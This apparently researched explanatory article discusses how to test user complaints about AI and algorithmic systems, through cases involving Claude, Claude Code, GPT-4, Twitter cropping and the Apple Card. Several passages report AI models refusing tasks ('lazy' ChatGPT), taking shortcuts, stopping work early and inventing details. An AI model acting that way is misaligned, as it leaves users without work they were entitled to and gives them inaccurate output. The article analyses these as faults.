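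Newer tools have the same fault. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six image-editing models and counted about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. The models made more of these changes to older faces and to men's faces, especially those of dark-skinned men. An edit test could therefore find a false difference between groups because the tool damaged one group's photos more.

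Ramesh and colleagues used automated checks to discard edits that also changed other features. Of 26,733 pairs in which the requested change had worked, only 11,821 left the other features unchanged. Without that check, measured error rates rose for most combinations of feature and group. In a survey, a majority of respondents agreed that the edit met the requirements in only 63% of the accepted pairs.

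Another way to deal with side effects is to give both sides of the comparison the same ones. *RATE* (2024), which studies models that score text, gives the example of a rewrite that also corrects typos. Comparing the original with the rewrite would include the effect of those corrections, so RATE rewrites the text again to restore the original property and compares the two rewrites. Passport staff could likewise darken the frames, edit that photo to make them clear again, and compare the two edited photos. This works if the tool leaves similar traces whether it darkens or clears the frames, and if those traces don't affect the detector more in one version than in the other.

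Unnatural combinations can also cause errors. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) changed people's faces but kept their bodies and clothes, which sometimes didn't match the new faces. The effects of gender remained when the researchers used only photos where face and body matched, so the mismatch was not the main cause of those effects.

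Staff can't test some suspected causes by editing the prompt. If users blame an update, for example, staff need the old version of the model. Other causes can appear in a prompt in several ways. A prompt can indicate a patient's gender through a pronoun, a name or the word "female", and Yang and colleagues point out that these may affect a model differently. Changing one of them tests only that wording, so staff should try several wordings before blaming gender itself.

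### How many real failures does the cause explain?

A cause that has a large effect in an edit test may account for very few real failures. Suppose that adding a strong reflection to the lenses makes the passport detector miss half the glasses, but only 40 of the month's 100,000 photos have such a reflection. Reflections would explain about 20 of the 1,000 misses. Raising the glasses lowers the failure rate by 4 percentage points, but 14,000 photos show clear frames worn low, so their position explains about 560 misses. The test did not include the 6,000 photos of other frames worn low. If the effect is the same for those frames, position explains another 240 misses.

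These numbers need not add up to the total. If the detector failed only when frames were both clear and low, darkening them would prevent about 560 misses, and raising them would prevent the same 560. Adding the two figures would count each of those misses twice.

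## What did investigations of real user complaints find?

Investigators rarely examine real complaints as thoroughly as those at the invented passport office. The company responsible usually investigates itself, and outsiders rarely see its data. But in six cases from 2019 to 2026, investigators published enough to compare what users thought had gone wrong, and why, with the evidence.

### Claude, August to September 2025

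In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, but it opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Some users suspected the company of deliberately reducing quality. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says that the company never reduces quality in response to demand, the time of day or server load, and that three infrastructure faults caused the problems.

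From 5 August, a routing fault sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic among its servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. This figure is higher because it counts users instead of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

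These percentages measure how many requests were misrouted and how many users sent them. They are not failure rates, because Anthropic does not say how often a misrouted request led to a wrong answer. It gives no percentages for the other two faults.

On 25 August, a configuration error made Claude occasionally produce out-of-place text, such as Thai characters in an English answer. Around the same time, new code exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip. As a result, the step that chooses Claude's next word sometimes dropped the most probable candidate. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

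Anthropic confirmed the compiler fault in its Haiku 3.5 model but could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4, where it undid the change as a precaution. Its 9 September status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), had listed both models as affected by what seems to be the same fault. For Opus 3, the company relied on user reports that matched the symptoms, which is weaker evidence.

Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups missed these faults. Anthropic says the evaluations were noisy and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A rare fault also has little effect on a benchmark score. If 0.8% of 1,000 test questions went to the wrong server, the score could fall by at most 0.8 percentage points, which is well within the 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points either way on a score of 80%. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously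 on its live systems, where the routing fault occurred.

Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially ones that users had not reported. This made failed cases hard to find and would have made a random sample hard to audit. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Three faults were causing different symptoms on different platforms, so the pooled complaints looked like random variation.

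Outsiders could check very little. Users had their own strange answers as evidence, and Anthropic published code that reproduces the compiler fault, but only Anthropic has the logs behind the 0.8%, 16% and 30% figures. The faults are enough to explain the complaints, but they don't rule out a deliberate reduction in quality.

### Claude Code, March to April 2026

The next wave of complaints concerned Claude Code. According to a mid-April report in Fortune (2026), developers said that Claude increasingly ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes in complex work. People again speculated about the company's motives and about whether it could serve all its new customers.

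Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product and said neither the models nor its API had got worse. The dates and symptoms below come from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| In effect, 2026 | Change | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
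| 26 March to 10 April | After an idle hour, earlier reasoning deleted on every turn instead of once | Forgetfulness, repetition, usage limits running out faster |
| 16 to 20 April | New instruction limiting the length of answers | Worse code |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad decline. Going by their dates, only the lower effort setting could account for complaints from most of March, and none of the three was in effect between 10 and 16 April.

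Anthropic deliberately lowered the effort setting after its tests found slightly lower intelligence but much shorter delays. Users who suspected an intentional trade-off were partly right, but it was not secret, because the company announced the change in the product. Users could test this cause themselves by setting the effort back to high.

The bug that deleted earlier reasoning got past code reviews, automated tests and use by staff, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. Idle sessions are routine for some users, although Anthropic calls them a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post about the company's article, Willison (2026) reported having 11 such sessions open and estimated spending more time in them than in new ones.

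The new instruction limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of testing before release had found no decline. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, in effect an edit test of each line. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

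However, the company tried several evaluations and reported the one that showed a drop, so the true drop may be smaller than 3%. It did not publish the number of test cases or a margin of error. Two models showed the same drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although the models are closely related and answered the same questions.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* cites a Reddit user who found the length limits still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user wrote a script to counteract them and got better results, which InfoQ considers confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script targeted five suspected failings at once, so the improvement can't be credited to counteracting the length limits alone.

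### Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 sessions

Earlier in April, Stella Laurenzo had filed a GitHub issue that proposed a different cause. According to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), Ben Vanik did the data analysis and Claude wrote it up. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) used logs from 6,852 Claude Code sessions between 30 January and 1 April, which contained 234,760 actions such as reading or editing a file.

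| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files Claude had not recently read | Estimated reasoning, median characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 2,200 (to 8 February) |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 720 (late February), 560 (1 to 5 March) |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 600 (from 12 March) |

Anthropic began hiding Claude's reasoning from users on 5 March and was hiding all of it by 12 March. Vanik estimated the length of the reasoning from a signature attached to each block. Where both were visible, their lengths had a correlation of 0.971. Vanik concluded that Claude was reasoning less and therefore editing files without checking them first, and that the decline in quality coincided precisely with the hiding of the reasoning.

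Its own figures contradict the second conclusion. Reasoning and file reading both fell mostly before 5 March, and the estimated amount of reasoning hardly changed afterwards.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on the issue and posted the reply on Hacker News as bcherny. He explained that hiding the reasoning affects only the display, and that locally stored logs would lack the reasoning even though it had taken place. But he named two changes that could have reduced the reasoning itself. On 9 February, Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason, and in early March it lowered the default effort. The introduction of adaptive thinking fits the timing of the February decline much better than the hiding does.

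The user's work had also changed. The user ran one to three sessions at a time in February, but five to ten or more in March, across ten projects. The published counts imply about 1,200 edits in the first period and 14,900 in the last, which was only two days longer. New projects and unsupervised sessions may involve fewer reads per edit even if the model behaves the same way. Comparing similar tasks within one project would have controlled for some of these differences, but the analysis does not report such a comparison.

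The user's script for catching phrases such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. The earlier count may be zero only because the script did not yet exist, since the user wrote it in response to those phrases and had not needed it earlier.

The analysis tested a popular theory that Claude reasons less during US working hours, but after 8 March, estimated reasoning was 17.7% lower outside those hours. The analysis then identified 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. as the worst hours and inferred that Anthropic rations reasoning when its servers are busy. Because those two hours were chosen from 24 after looking at the data, the pattern needed checking on new data.

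Five transcripts from another user gave better evidence about reasoning. bcherny reported that the effort setting was high throughout, but that Claude did not reason at all on the turns where it invented details. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected adaptive thinking was the cause and suggested turning it off, which would also let users run an edit test. He did not say how many turns without reasoning were correct, so the effect of skipping reasoning on the failure rate is unknown.

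Anthropic's later article does not list adaptive thinking among the causes. InfoQ says the symptoms in Laurenzo's report closely match the three product changes, but the decline in these logs began before any of those changes, and its cause is still unclear.

### Did GPT-4 slow down for the holidays?

In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy and was refusing tasks. OpenAI said this was unintentional and that it was looking into a fix, according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*. Some users suggested that the model had learned from human writing that people work less in December, and was responding to the date in its instructions.

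Rob Lynch tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 477 times with a May date and 477 times with a December date. The answers averaged 4,298 in length for May and 4,086 for December, about 5% less. In the post, which Willison quotes, Lynch reported a p-value below 0.00000023 from a t-test.

Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the lengths did not follow the normal distribution that a t-test assumes. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that Arawjo repeated the experiment with a more suitable test and found no significant difference. CIO Dive mentions other users who had trouble reproducing the result.

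The objection to the t-test is not very strong by itself. With 477 answers in each group, the averages are almost normally distributed unless a few answers are enormously long. The failed replications matter more, if they were large enough. Lynch's p-value implies a standard deviation of about 630, so a replication would need roughly 140 answers from each month to have an 80% chance of detecting the same difference.

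Lynch's experiment was an edit test because it changed only the date, but it used one task and had no control edit. Comparing May with several other months would have shown whether December was unusual or whether any change of date changed the response length. Even a real 5% difference in length would explain little about why ChatGPT refused tasks. Arawjo also thought the difference was too small for users to notice, according to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*.

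### Did GPT-4 forget how to recognise primes?

In 2023, many users became convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse, and some claimed that OpenAI had reduced its quality to save money. OpenAI denied it. In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions. When asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* repeated these figures.

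All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested both versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing and only the usual guess had changed.

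In October, Chen and colleagues published a revision that added 500 composites. The first two rows below follow from the results they report.

| GPT-4's correct answers | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

Here the March version recognised most composites, probably because they were easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which excluded numbers with a factor below 30 so that a model couldn't succeed just by looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. The March version could evidently recognise these easier composites, and the June version really was worse on this test.

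That still doesn't establish a loss of ability. When prompted to think step by step, the March version of GPT-4 wrote 638 characters on average, and the June version wrote about four. Without that instruction, the gap in scores was much smaller, with the March version at 59.6% and the June version at 51.0%.

Results on a second task, counting "happy numbers" (another property that takes several steps of arithmetic to check), suggest the same thing. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% when the prompt asked for steps, but rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%, when it didn't. GPT-4 seems to have done worse mainly because it had stopped writing out its steps. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a change in behaviour rather than capability, but add that it can be just as disruptive for someone whose prompts stop working.

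The study's result for programming also depended on what counted as a failure. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A post in *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)* on OpenAI's forum shows that once outsiders removed the marks from the published answers, 35 of 50 June programs passed the tests, compared with 26 in March. The revised study reports the same rates, 70% for June and 52% for March.

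Zou told Scientific American that it is very difficult to say whether GPT-4 is getting better or worse in general. Zaharia confirmed that the team was not alleging that OpenAI had deliberately made the model worse. Outsiders could check this study far more thoroughly than either of Anthropic's, because the researchers had released their prompts and answers and OpenAI still offered both versions to developers.

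### Twitter's image cropping

In autumn 2020, Twitter users posted examples in which the site's automatic crop kept a light-skinned face and cut out a dark-skinned one. Others complained that it focused on women's bodies instead of their faces. The cropping program predicted which point in a picture people would look at first and centred the crop there.

A handful of examples can't establish a modest preference, especially if people mainly share the striking ones. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Twitter researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) therefore joined photos of two people from different groups and recorded which person the program chose. Without bias, the program would choose each group half the time.

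Twitter reported a difference from parity of 4% in favour of white people over Black people, and 8% in favour of women over men. The preference for white people was 7% among women and 2% among men. If 4% means that white people won 54% of the comparisons, a user would have needed about 1,200 random pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The users who complained about skin colour were therefore right about the direction of the bias. The results did not support the other complaint. The crop centred on something other than the head in about 3 of every 100 pictures in each group, and this was usually an object such as the number on a sports shirt.

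Yee and colleagues found that relying on a single highest-scoring point was one contributing factor. If one face scores 51 and the other 49, the program chooses the first every time, so a tiny difference in scores decides the whole crop. Twitter decided to let people choose how to crop their pictures.

Outsiders could rerun this study because Twitter released its code and model. Prabhu's *Critique on “Image Cropping on Twitter”* praised the release but criticised the study. *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report* used the released program on photos of homes and belongings and found that it favoured cheap rooms and expensive objects, a pattern that the original complaints had not mentioned.

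### The Apple Card

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that the Apple Card had offered him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple described a similar gap. The entrepreneur blamed sex discrimination and suspected the algorithm that set the limits.

The New York State Department of Financial Services examined records from Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the Apple Card, and interviewed people who had complained. It also ran a regression on nearly 400,000 applications from New York residents. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of unlawful discrimination.

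The bank also explained its decision in every individual complaint the regulator asked about, citing factors such as income, debt and missed payments. Partners in a couple typically had different credit scores, and sometimes only one was named on the mortgage or had several credit cards. Many couples had assumed that shared finances entitled them to the same terms.

A woman may have a shorter credit history because the couple's loans are in her husband's name, and adjusting for credit history removes the part of any gap in credit limits that this causes. The adjusted comparison is appropriate for the legal question of whether the bank treated comparable applicants alike, but it does not show that women and men received the same limits on average. The regulator also warned that credit scores can reflect past discrimination.

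The report gives no approval rates or average limits by sex, no regression coefficients and no complete list of the characteristics it adjusted for. The data are not public either, so outsiders have to trust the regulator's analysis, though the regulator was independent of the bank. The regulator did find a problem with customer service. The bank could not explain its decisions to customers at the time and made them wait six months to appeal.

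### How often were users right?

| Case | Had something gone wrong? | Was the suspected cause right? | Could outsiders repeat the analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2025 | Yes | Probably not | Hardly at all |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Yes | Partly: some changes reduced reasoning, but hiding it did not | In part |
| GPT-4 in December 2023 | Unclear, though OpenAI took the complaints seriously | No good evidence | Yes |
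| GPT-4 from March to June 2023 | Partly: worse on some tasks, better on others | No evidence of deliberate reduction | Yes |
| Twitter, 2020 | Yes for skin colour, no for women's bodies | Users described a bias, not a mechanism | Yes |
| Apple Card, 2019 | Poor service, but no evidence of discrimination | No evidence | No |

In three of the six cases, users' main complaint was correct, and in a fourth it was partly correct. Users were worse at explaining the problem. They suggested a cause in five cases, and the evidence partly supports only one of those causes. This is understandable, because a Claude user could not see a routing error and an Apple Card customer could not see other people's credit files.

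These counts are weak evidence about complaints in general, because the six cases are not a random sample. A company has more reason to publish an investigation when it has found and fixed a fault than when it has found nothing. Researchers and journalists also prefer complaints that are already famous. Most complaints never get a public investigation, and nobody knows how many of those are correct. To find out, a company would have to investigate a random sample of complaints and publish every result, even when it found no fault.
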